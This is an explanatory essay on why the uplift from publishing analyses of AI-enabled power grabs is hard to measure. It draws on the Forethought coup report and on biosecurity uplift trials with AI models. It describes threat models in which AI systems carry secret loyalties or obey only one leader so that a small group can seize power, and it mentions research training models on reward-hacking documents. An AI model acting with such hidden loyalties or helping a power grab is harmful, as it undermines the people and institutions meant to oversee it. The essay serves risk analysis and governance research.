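# Why the uplift from publications on AI-enabled power grabs is hard to measure

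## What it means for a publication to give uplift

An AI-enabled power grab is an illegitimate seizure or entrenchment of political power by a small group using advanced AI. Researchers have begun to publish studies of how one could happen, so that governments and AI companies can act before anyone tries. Such a study is a governance analysis, which is a published account of how institutions could fail or how people could protect them. Because anyone can read it, an analysis that identifies a gap in the oversight of military AI can help an official who hopes to exploit the gap as well as one who wants to close it.

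Uplift is the difference something makes to an actor's chance of causing a harm. The term is common in biosecurity, where researchers estimate uplift with controlled trials. Nobody has measured it for a governance analysis of power grabs. This is difficult partly because uplift depends on who reads the analysis, what those readers would have known anyway, and what their opponents do in response.

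### The Forethought report of April 2025

In April 2025, Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, would allow a small group, or even one person, to stage a coup in an established democracy. They name three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where leaders could replace soldiers, civil servants and engineers with AI systems that obey only them, and so would no longer need human supporters who might refuse. The second is secret loyalty, where someone could build AI systems that appear to serve an institution but advance that person's interests. The third is exclusive access, where a few people could control far more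 capable AI than everyone else and use it to gain power.

The authors see heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects (the organisations that build the most capable systems) as the most likely actors. In a footnote, they say that they make no claims about how common such actors are, and that in the most plausible scenarios the person wants only a moderate amount of power at first. They call the risk "alarmingly high" but give no probability.

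Davidson and colleagues do not explain how they decided how much detail to publish. Their report contains short invented scenarios and a survey of broad routes to power, and one footnote lists routes they considered and left out, but they do not connect any of these choices with the risk of misuse. *AI-enabled coups*, the post on the forum LessWrong that announced the report, does not contain such reasoning either. The post urges readers to act, "especially those at labs or governments", which shows whom they hoped to reach. They clearly know the trade-off, because they want AI companies to publish information about their capabilities and safeguards but accept redactions where full disclosure would enable misuse.

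Later in 2025, Hadshar dealt with the problem more directly in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It lists several ways work against power concentration could backfire. One is that published accounts of how small groups could gain power might give power-seeking people ideas. The profile also says that work on countermeasures, such as audits and transparency rules, is less useful to a power-seeker than detailed descriptions of the threat. It offers no data for either judgement.

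### Comparing two worlds

Take one actor and a fixed period. The risk that this actor carries out a successful power grab is the chance of an attempt, *a*, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, *s*. Uplift is the difference between that product in two worlds:

uplift = *a′s′* − *as*

The plain letters describe the baseline, which is what the actor would know and do if the publication did not exist. The primed letters describe what the actor would know and do with the publication available.

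The baseline is what the actor would have learned without the publication, including anything they would have learned after it came out. Over ten years, an ambitious official may reach the same ideas by reading, hiring advisers and asking AI models. Even people who know the subject well find it hard to say how soon. Interviewing Davidson for 80,000 Hours in April 2025, Rob Wiblin remarked that the danger seemed "a relatively obvious issue once you point it out". Davidson answered that it was surprisingly neglected, although the researcher Carl Shulman had been talking about it for a few years. This exchange is consistent with two different baselines. The issue may be obvious enough that a would-be power-grabber would probably have noticed it unaided, in which case a report adds almost nothing. Or it may become obvious only after someone points it out, in which case pointing it out is most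 of what a report contributes.

The formula gives either gross or net uplift, depending on whose learning the primes include. Gross uplift is the change in risk that comes only from what would-be power-grabbers learn from a publication. Net uplift is gross uplift minus the risk removed by what defenders learn from the same publication. Defenders are the people who could prevent a power grab or refuse to go along with it, such as legislators, judges, auditors, officers, and employees of AI companies.

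As an invented example, suppose that without the publication, an actor has a 2% chance of attempting a power grab over ten years, and an attempt has a 10% chance of success.

| World | Chance of an attempt | Chance an attempt succeeds | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: no publication | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Only the would-be power-grabber learns | 2.2% | 11% | 0.242% |
| Defenders learn as well | 2.2% | 9% | 0.198% |

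Among 100,000 actors of this kind, 200 would succeed in the baseline world. If only the would-be power-grabbers learned from the publication, 242 would succeed. If defenders learned from it too, 198 would. Gross uplift is therefore 0.042 percentage points, a rise of about a fifth, while net uplift is −0.002 percentage points. The publication has made the world very slightly safer, even though it made attempts more common.

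A small change in the chance of success can also change whether the publication helps or hurts. With attempts at 2.2%, the net effect is zero when the chance of success is about 9.09%. The publication does a little good at 9% and a little harm at 9.1%. Just to tell whether it helped or hurt, an investigator would have to estimate the success rate of an event that has never happened, and do so to within a tenth of a percentage point. Real cases may be less finely balanced, but that isn't guaranteed.

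Defenders can also lower the chance of an attempt, an effect the table leaves out. Davidson and colleagues suggest that many people might seize power only if it were easy, and that safeguards could therefore prevent most attempts by removing the opportunity. If defenders in the example also reduced the chance of an attempt to 1.5%, the risk would fall to 0.135%, a much larger change than the one in the table. Much of the case for publishing depends on this effect, which is hard to observe because people who never find an opportunity leave no record of having wanted one.

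The total risk from several actors is roughly the sum of their individual risks, as long as each is small. A publication can lower one of these risks while raising another. In an example from the 80,000 Hours profile, stricter government oversight of AI companies might make a power grab by a company harder but one by government officials easier. A publication that persuaded a legislature to adopt such oversight would have negative net uplift for company leaders and positive net uplift for the officials who gained control. Judging whether the public was better off would require adding the two changes in risk.

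### When disclosure helps attackers and when it helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the features of a field that decide whether attackers or defenders gain more. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics of that decision borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and then tell the public. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the lesson carries over to AI. They took the idea of an offense-defense balance from international relations, where it means the relative ease of attacking and defending, and applied it to scientific knowledge.

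Two things limit what attackers gain from a publication. They may get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves, hearing it from one another or reading it in someone else's work. Or they may be unable to absorb and apply it, because they do not read research, because the publication leaves out too much of what they would need, or because knowledge written down for defence does not convert into a method of attack. A publication therefore most helps actors who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not capable enough to find it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

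The same two limits apply to defenders, and three further conditions matter: how many more people start to work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. These conditions explain why neighbouring fields disclose their findings so differently. Software makers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master-key systems, one building at a time, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Nuclear engineering in the 1960s was worse still for defenders, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

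Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI research to favour defenders less than computer security research does, because much misuse of AI exploits social habits. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice by phone, for example, exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, which no software update can remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases within AI. They consider only security, and add that the other benefits of open science may still justify publishing.

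The framework addresses technical research, so applying it to governance analyses takes some judgement. Davidson and colleagues propose rules, contracts, audits and divided command, which institutions adopt slowly. But only a few AI developers and governments would have to adopt them, which is far easier than changing the locks on every building. Timing also helped defenders. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that AI was still too limited to assist much with a coup, so defenders could use the report immediately, before attackers could. That head start shrinks as AI improves, and it helps only if defenders use it.

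Knowledge about weak institutions is also far easier to use for both defence and attack than a centrifuge design is. A published warning to a legislature that nobody audits a certain kind of system also informs everyone else, including people who might exploit the gap.

A more serious complication is that the framework treats attackers and defenders as different people. That is mostly true in computer security, where the company that fixes a program is not the one attacking it. In AI-enabled power grabs, the groups overlap. The people best placed to adopt the safeguards work at AI companies and in governments, and the people most likely to attempt a power grab lead those same companies and governments. Shevlane and Dafoe mention the option of sharing sensitive knowledge only within a trusted community. Here, a private briefing for senior officials might reach the readers who matter most for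 gross uplift, while leaving out the journalists, junior staff and opposition politicians who could stop them. Davidson argued in the interview that broad transparency is a good general remedy, because nearly everyone who holds some power today would lose it if one small group took it all. On that view, wide publication helps defenders more than a restricted briefing would.

The Goldilocks zone, meaning the readers for whom a publication could make the largest difference, also looks unusual here. It probably consists of people with real institutional power who had never considered an AI-enabled power grab. An ordinary reader with no position in a government, an army or an AI company can do almost nothing with the knowledge, however well they understand it. A head of state is in a position to use it, but has advisers who could work much of it out. How many people fall between these two cases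 is close to the question that Davidson and colleagues declined to answer.

Private access to strong AI would narrow the zone further. A leader who can put strategic questions to a very capable model has less need of a public report, so the better the actor's AI, the smaller the gross uplift from publication is likely to be. AI models can also read publications themselves. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses whether models could learn bad behaviour from public writing about it. One reason it gives for not being too worried is the amount of text involved. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on documents about reward hacking (gaming a scoring system), the larger of their two collections had about 112 million words, far more than a small group of authors could publish on one threat. This argument applies only to training, because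 a model that searches the web can pass on the content of a single report to anyone who asks.

Researchers often say that their paper does no harm because another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend a different baseline, in which researchers leave this out of the decision and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Suppose that ten papers contain the same idea. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so each has an uplift of zero, yet removing all ten might leave some readers without the idea. The uplift of the Forethought report therefore has to be estimated separately from the uplift of everything published on AI-enabled power grabs.

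### Three routes from text to action

Most of the framework concerns what attackers can do. It largely assumes that they want to attack, which is reasonable for thieves and hostile states but less so for people who hold high office legitimately. A governance analysis could give such people the idea of a power grab, improve a plan they already have, or make success look more likely.

Giving someone the idea of seizing power raises the chance that they will attempt it. Davidson and colleagues describe a leader who consults an AI model that has no safeguards and learns from it that seizing power would serve the leader's aims best. They give this as a reason to restrict access to such models. A public report could in principle give someone the same idea, but its reader would be in a worse position than someone talking privately with a model, because the reader also sees a list of countermeasures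 and knows that rivals, journalists and employees may have read the same report.

A publication that improves a plan raises its chance of success, and the size of the effect depends heavily on detail. Someone who already commands troops gains little from reading that control of military AI could matter in a coup, but could gain more from an account of weaknesses in specific institutions. Detail also helps defenders, since auditors have to know what to look for. Cutting it therefore reduces gross uplift but may also reduce the protection that defenders gain, and there is no general rule for which loss is larger.

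A publication can also change what readers believe about the odds of a successful power grab. Someone who wants power and already knows how they might take it may hold back because failure seems certain. If a respected research group argues that one person could seize control of an established democracy, that reader may grow bolder without learning anything of practical use, even if the argument is wrong. Beliefs about the odds can also affect the outcome. Davidson and colleagues note that coups often succeed by creating an impression that success is inevitable, which discourages resistance. A report published years earlier is at most a remote contributor to that impression, and a report that teaches officers how the impression is created could weaken it.

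Fear works through the same beliefs. The 80,000 Hours profile warns that if everyone thinks everyone else is trying to consolidate power, some may try to seize it first. A commenter under the LessWrong announcement similarly said that fear of the other side can lead people to want more power themselves. Another raised the deliberately cynical possibility that leaders would respond to the danger by installing their own allies to supervise AI companies. Such a leader might sincerely believe this was prevention, but it could also be the entrenchment that the publication set out to prevent. In that case, what looks like defenders learning from the publication should be counted as uplift to a power grab.

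These routes can change the two terms of the formula in opposite directions. Suppose a publication convinces the actor in the earlier example that a power grab is easier than it really is. The actor becomes willing to try in poor conditions, so the chance of an attempt rises from 2% to 3%, but the chance that an attempt succeeds falls from 10% to 6%. The risk of a successful power grab drops from 0.2% to 0.18%, so uplift is negative. However, attempts are now 50% more likely, and the formula leaves out the harm from failed coups, which also kill people and damage institutions.

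## What controlled trials measure in biosecurity

Biosecurity researchers have measured part of this formula by experiment. They worry that an AI model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon, so they run controlled uplift trials. They randomly give some participants an aid and compare the two groups' results, using the group without the aid as a stand-in for the baseline. Because the researchers ask everyone to attempt the task, a trial can estimate the change in *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but gives no information about *a*, the chance that someone attempts a harm.

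Researchers cannot let volunteers build a weapon, so they measure a proxy outcome, a safe result that stands in for the harm. Some have used laboratory work with harmless materials, and others have used test questions or written plans. The size of the uplift they find depends a good deal on which proxy they choose.

### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of novices in a real laboratory. The participants were 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks and received no technical instruction. Three of the tasks made up a core sequence, and the preregistered main outcome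 was the share of participants who completed all three.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that usually block dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked the internet group from AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines. Everyone took the same four-hour lesson in using AI before the assignment, so the lesson could not favour either group.

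The participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two couriers collected samples under code names, and samples from both groups were tested in the same batches. Hong and colleagues also decided how to analyse the data before they learned who was in which group. Without such precautions, an assessor who expects AI to help may rate the AI group's work more highly.

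Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference, but they could not rule out that AI cut the completion rate to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it would have been.

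A trial with 153 participants sounds big enough to do better. Its precision, however, depends mainly on how many people succeeded, and only nine did. A standard approximation shows why:

standard error of ln(risk ratio) ≈ √(1/*x*₁ − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*x*₀ − 1/*n*₀)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₀ are the numbers of people who succeeded with and without AI, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the sizes of the two groups. With four and five successes, the terms 1/4 and 1/5 add up to 0.45, while the two terms for group size add up to less than 0.03. The table applies the formula to the actual result and to two invented ones. Hong and colleagues used a more exact method, so their interval differs slightly from the one in the first row.

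| Case | Completed with AI | Completed without AI | Risk ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 0.79 | 0.22 to 2.83 |
| Same rates, twice as many people | 8 of 154 | 10 of 152 | 0.79 | 0.32 to 1.95 |
| Completion rates that the planners assumed | 31 of 77 | 14 of 76 | 2.19 | 1.27 to 3.77 |

Doubling the size of the trial would still have left it unclear whether AI helped or hindered. Higher completion rates would have settled the question, and Hong and colleagues had expected much higher ones. They planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters who answered a companion survey predicted 12.0% and 27.0%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

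Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. For a typical task of this kind, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.42. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This estimate is more informative than the main result, but they did the analysis after the fact, so it deserves less trust than a planned one.

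Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. On one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI seems to have helped people start and keep going more than it helped them finish the whole sequence.

Both groups named YouTube most often as a helpful resource, but their opinions of AI moved in opposite directions. Between the second week and the eighth, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people in the AI group became less convinced that it had. Estimating uplift by asking people how useful something would be is therefore likely to produce errors.

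The trial also left out much of what a real project would involve. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because the same models might help more if users had more practice or better tools.

### Test questions

The effect of AI looks much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight sets of test questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI over two months. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, were each randomly assigned to work with or without AI, usually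 on a single task.

The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues could compare novices with experts on four of the test sets, and on three of them novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The AI models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

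Participants in both trials used several of the same models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. The people and tasks differed, so the setting may not explain the whole gap between the results. But answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out, and Hong and colleagues conclude that strong test scores may overstate what AI adds in a laboratory. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what researchers want it to capture.

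Zhang and colleagues also had one result that bears directly on publications. On a long design problem, the internet group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534, which is no real difference. This was the only problem for which they gave participants the published paper it was based on. They suggest that the paper removed AI's advantage because people only had to understand the right source, not find it. If so, the right text and a capable AI model each help less when people already have the other. The evidence is weak, though, because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. They also gave the paper to both groups, so they could not measure the uplift from the paper itself.

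### Creating a plan and improving one

Writing a plan demands more of participants than answering questions, but they don't have to carry it out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study for Amazon that asked 527 non-experts to each plan a hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.

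The participants formed three groups. One group wrote plans using only the internet, then came back on a second day to revise them with an AI model that Amazon had not yet released. The other two groups wrote plans on one day only, one using only the internet and the other with the model. Gupta and colleagues compared first-day plans written with and without the model to measure how much it helped people create a plan, which they call generative uplift. They compared the revised plans with the original drafts to measure how much the model helped people improve a plan, which they call revisionist uplift.

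In at least one domain, the two moved significantly in opposite directions. A governance analysis might likewise help a reader who has no plan a great deal and one who already has a plan very little, or the reverse, and a single average would hide the difference.

Sixty-seven experts scored the plans for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which ones had involved the model. Two technical experts and two specialists in fields such as terrorism and organised crime read each plan, with more experts added when scores differed widely. Gupta and colleagues called uplift material only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale and the rise was statistically significant after correcting for the number of scores tested. The score had to meet both conditions for created plans and for improved ones. Only the radiological domain met this standard.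 After Amazon trained the model further and updated its filters, the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a repeat test.

The design has some weaknesses. No participants returned for a second day without the model, so the revised plans may have improved partly because participants had four more hours to work on them. Gupta and colleagues call the study a randomised trial, but they describe only how they balanced the groups by experience with AI, not how they randomly assigned participants. Their standard is also strict, so the model may have provided some uplift even in domains that did not meet it.

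Experts' scores are also only a rough guide to real success. In one domain, experts gave plans made with AI an average chance of at least 11% of causing mass casualties, while about 3% of recorded real plots had done so. If experts overestimate every plan's chance by the same amount, the comparison between groups is still valid, but the scores cannot be used as probabilities in a risk formula.

Anthropic's own trials point to a larger effect in biology, where Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan, either with the internet alone or with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as well. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to people who had used Claude 4 models, and found far fewer critical failures in their plans. In their table of earlier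 studies, Gupta and colleagues put the uplift at 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. (RAND's randomised red-team study of models from 2023 had found no significant difference.)

Those ratios come from groups of only eight to ten participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). That report compares seven AI companies and lists no such trial for the other six. Anthropic had also run a laboratory pilot with eight participants in 2024 and saw no evidence of uplift. The participants with only the internet did surprisingly well, which left AI little room to help.

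### Description instead of significance tests

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that significance testing is not worthwhile in trials this small. They randomly divided ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory into two groups of five, one with ChatGPT and one without. On the first attempt at a three-day task, three people in the ChatGPT group succeeded, compared with one in the other group. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

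Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal tests do not make sense because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what people do at each stage, including their mistakes, and treat these observations as a result in their own right. During preparations for the study, for example, an early version of the AI system repeatedly instructed volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate would not have revealed this. The observation also suggested that, as a safeguard, AI models could refuse to explain how to operate particular laboratory equipment.

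Descriptive accounts do not protect against mistaking chance for a real effect. Suppose that ChatGPT made no difference, and that four of the ten people were going to succeed on the first attempt whichever group they joined. Random assignment would still put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. Descriptive accounts also cannot put an upper limit on the effect, whereas the pooled interval from Hong and colleagues, though wide, makes a fivefold uplift on a typical laboratory task look very unlikely.

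Companies' behavior is hard to reconcile with Romero-Severson and colleagues' claim that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from uplift studies. Amazon retrained a model because of its results. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because its evaluations no longer let it confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Both companies had to decide whether an effect was large enough to act on. Researchers can still keep a detailed record alongside a formal test, as Hong and colleagues did when they tracked progress step by step.

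The pilot's advice on choosing a task is more persuasive. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that hardly anybody can complete without AI, because otherwise there is little uplift left to find. Most of their own internet group eventually succeeded, though experts had helped participants who were stuck. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the task was so hard that hardly anybody finished it even with AI. A useful task has to be hard to complete without AI but feasible with it, and researchers may not know whether a task meets both conditions until they have tried it on many people.

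### Reporting a trial and keeping it current

Readers can judge a trial only if they know how it was designed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting how AI models perform on chemical and biological test questions. It also gives preliminary advice on reporting uplift trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that researchers explain how they chose the task, whom they counted as a novice and how they recruited them, how they discouraged cheating, and how large an effect had to be for the trial to detect it.

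Each item on that list has a practical reason. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they must guess which traits matter and find volunteers who share them. Real attackers may be highly motivated, so payment should give volunteers a reason to persist. Participants who know one another may swap advice across groups. Many interviewees also strongly doubted that a written plan is a good proxy for a realistic threat, which counts against the Amazon study and Anthropic's trials, however careful the scoring.

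McCaslin and colleagues recognise that a report on dangerous capabilities can itself help someone misuse AI. They recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public version, showing them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. Readers can then have some confidence in work they cannot check themselves.

Even a well-reported trial goes out of date quickly. The Los Alamos volunteers used ChatGPT o1, and Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports better scientific reasoning than in Claude Opus 4.8, which was already newer than any Claude model Hong and colleagues tested. Current models may well give more uplift than the trials found. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that a laboratory trial can take months, so nobody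 can run one for every new model. They suggest running a few large trials to find out exactly where AI helps, then turning those points into quick tests for later models.

McCaslin and colleagues note that search engines now include AI and that websites increasingly carry AI-written text, so an internet-only control group is becoming harder to create. Such a group may also be the wrong baseline. If an attacker can already use last year's models, the uplift from a new model is only what it adds to them, and a trial that compares it with the internet alone would exaggerate the effect of releasing it.

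### What made the trials possible

Despite their flaws, these trials could produce numbers because researchers could recruit suitable people, withhold the aid from some of them, measure a safe proxy outcome and establish the baseline.

Recruitment was feasible because biosecurity researchers are worried here about novices, who are plentiful. Amazon's researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. In most domains, they accepted only people who had taken a relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. These volunteers do not share an attacker's motives, but they can have similar knowledge, which is what the aid should change.

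Withholding AI models was mostly a technical matter, because people reach them through a network and a firewall can block that access. When Hong and colleagues surveyed participants at the end of their trial, only four of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI tools, and excluding those four changed none of the conclusions.

Hong and colleagues could use a safe proxy because many laboratory skills are the same for dangerous and harmless materials. They could also define success in advance and measure it with instruments, so the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of a participant's performance. Gupta and colleagues had to rely on experts' opinions, but they could give every expert the same scale and hide which plans had involved AI.

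Hong and colleagues needed a control group to get a reliable baseline. For the core sequence, the forecasters predicted that 12.0% of people would succeed with the internet alone, and the planners assumed 18.8%. In the control group of 76 people, 6.6% succeeded.

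## Why the same trial cannot be run on a power-grab analysis

A research group could test a governance analysis the way biosecurity researchers test an AI model. It could recruit volunteers, randomly give half of them the analysis, ask everyone to plan a seizure of power in an invented country, and have experts score the plans without knowing who had read the analysis. The trial would be fairly cheap and would produce an uplift figure with a confidence interval. But the figure would only measure how much the analysis helps volunteers write plans, and writing a plan is much further from a real power grab than laboratory work is from making a biological weapon.

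*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out five principles for judging trials of this kind, four of them from a framework that social scientists have long used. One is construct validity, which is already a problem for test questions in biosecurity. Internal validity concerns whether the aid caused the difference between the groups. External validity concerns whether a finding holds for other people, tasks and settings. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data are precise enough to support the claim. The fifth principle, transparency, concerns whether outsiders can see what the researchers did and repeat it. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another; for example, a sound comparison of a badly chosen outcome still gives "a credible answer to the wrong question".

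The guidelines also include a check on whether a claim fits into one sentence that names the people and task, what the researchers assigned, the change in a stated outcome, the comparison and the period. A claim that doesn't fit probably goes beyond the evidence. The table applies this check to the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and to the trial that would settle the question about power grabs.

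| Part of the claim | Laboratory trial | Trial of a power-grab analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People | Novices from the Boston area | People in a position to attempt a power grab |
| What some of them receive | AI models | The published analysis |
| Outcome | Completing three laboratory tasks | A successful power grab |
| Comparison | The internet without AI | A world in which nobody published the analysis |
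| Period | Eight weeks | Ten years, say |

Hong and colleagues could provide everything in the middle column. Researchers would have to replace all the entries in the right-hand column with something more manageable, because nobody could provide them.

Such replacements are common even in ordinary uplift trials. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run trials of AI in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. Their trials ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, and seven of the 16 studies they discussed concerned misuse. The interviewees described milder forms of most of the problems below.

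### Too few people, and the wrong ones

A trial that waited for real power grabs would need far more participants than exist. In the invented example used earlier, an actor's risk of carrying out a successful power grab over ten years rises from 0.2% to 0.242% when only would-be power-grabbers learn from the publication. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group to detect such a difference:

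*n* ≈ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the two risks, *z*₁ depends on how strict the significance test is, and *z*₂ depends on how reliably the trial should detect a real effect. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84, and each group needs about 196,000 people. The guidelines recommend a stricter level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, which raises the number to about 333,000.

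The world has roughly 200 heads of government. If all of them took part in the trial and half received the publication, there would be about a two-in-three chance that nobody in either group seized power. Adding generals and the leaders of AI companies would still leave far too few participants.

Researchers would therefore have to use volunteers and a proxy outcome. Paskov and colleagues report that in many safety studies, researchers cannot recruit the people they most want to study, so they rely on students or professionals whose motives and constraints differ from those of real adversaries. One interviewee studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

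Volunteers in biosecurity trials need only match an attacker's knowledge, but a power grab depends most on the position of the person attempting it, which researchers cannot give to volunteers. A law student who stands in for a lawyer is at least training to become one, while a student who plays a head of state has no troops, loyal subordinates, intelligence briefings or enemies.

Substituting students for officials could bias the result in either direction. Students might gain more than a head of state would, because they start with less knowledge and have no advisers. Or they might gain less, because a serving minister would see at once how a general point applied to a particular department. Since researchers do not know the direction of the bias, they cannot treat the students' result as an upper or lower limit on the effect.

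Former officials and retired officers would be better stand-ins, but recruitment would still distort the sample. Someone who seriously hoped to seize power would have good reasons to refuse to take part, or to perform badly on purpose.

### Keeping a published text from the control group

A firewall kept nearly all of Hong and colleagues' control group away from AI, but it is harder to keep a control group away from a published argument. Someone who has never opened the report may come across its main ideas in a newspaper, in conversation, or in an answer from an AI model that has searched the web.

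Researchers distinguish between contamination, when people in the control group get the aid directly, and spillover, when its effects reach them through other people. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a bigger problem with AI than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. Others suggested restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty for participants who later admitted breaking the rules. These measures can work for software over a few weeks, but they would not work for an idea over ten years. An amnesty would miss many cases because people often forget where they picked up an idea.

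The measured effect shrinks when people in the control group learn the analysis's main ideas elsewhere. If 90% of the group given the analysis absorb those ideas, and 60% of the control group do too, the measured difference is only 30% of the full effect, assuming the ideas affect everyone who absorbs them equally. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the measured effect, so the trial needs about 11 times as many people as one in which everyone given the analysis, and nobody in the control group, absorbs the ideas.

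Keeping the control group from learning what the report says would create a different problem. Comparing that group with people who were given the report would measure only the effect of reading it. Publication also affects people who hear about the report from others, such as a general who learns about it from the news.

Defenders can also act on the analysis, which makes a trial harder still. If a legislature reads it and tightens its rules, every would-be power-grabber in that country faces the tighter rules, whichever arm of the trial they are in. The usual remedy, which the guidelines recommend, is to randomise whole groups of people who affect one another, such as classes or work teams. Here the groups would be countries, but there are only about 200 of them, and a report released in one can be read in others.

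Researchers could get a cleaner comparison by running the trial before publication, with a confidential draft. That would measure what a reader gains in the first days beyond what had already been published. But the baseline also includes what the control group might have learned or worked out in the following years, which this trial would miss.

### No single task stands in for success

A laboratory trial can be judged by whether a sample contains what it should, but a power grab succeeds or fails because of what other people do. Soldiers may refuse orders, officials may delay, courts may rule against the leader and be obeyed or ignored, and crowds may appear. These groups also watch each other. An officer who expects colleagues to comply is more likely to comply, so the same plan could succeed one week and fail in another.

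A volunteer's written plan doesn't show how thousands of people would react to it. Experts could score the plan for realism, but they would be guessing at those reactions and would have few results to check their guesses against. Gupta and colleagues could compare their experts' scores with a record of real plots, but nobody has such a record for power grabs that rely on advanced AI.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that construct and measurement validity were the leading concerns about randomised trials among the experts interviewed. Paskov and colleagues heard similar worries. One interviewee, who was working on a cybersecurity trial, asked who would care about the uplift if the task was unrealistic. Another pointed out that researchers have to restrict a scenario to a few pathways to study anything, and that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on the rest.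 Politics has an especially wide range of pathways, so a trial that found no uplift for one kind of power grab in one invented country would leave nearly all of them untested.

Some of the technology also does not exist yet. AI has improved quickly since Davidson and colleagues wrote their report, but no leader can yet run an army or a ministry on it. Participants would have to imagine such a system or work with people pretending to be one, and their results would depend on what the researchers told them it could do.

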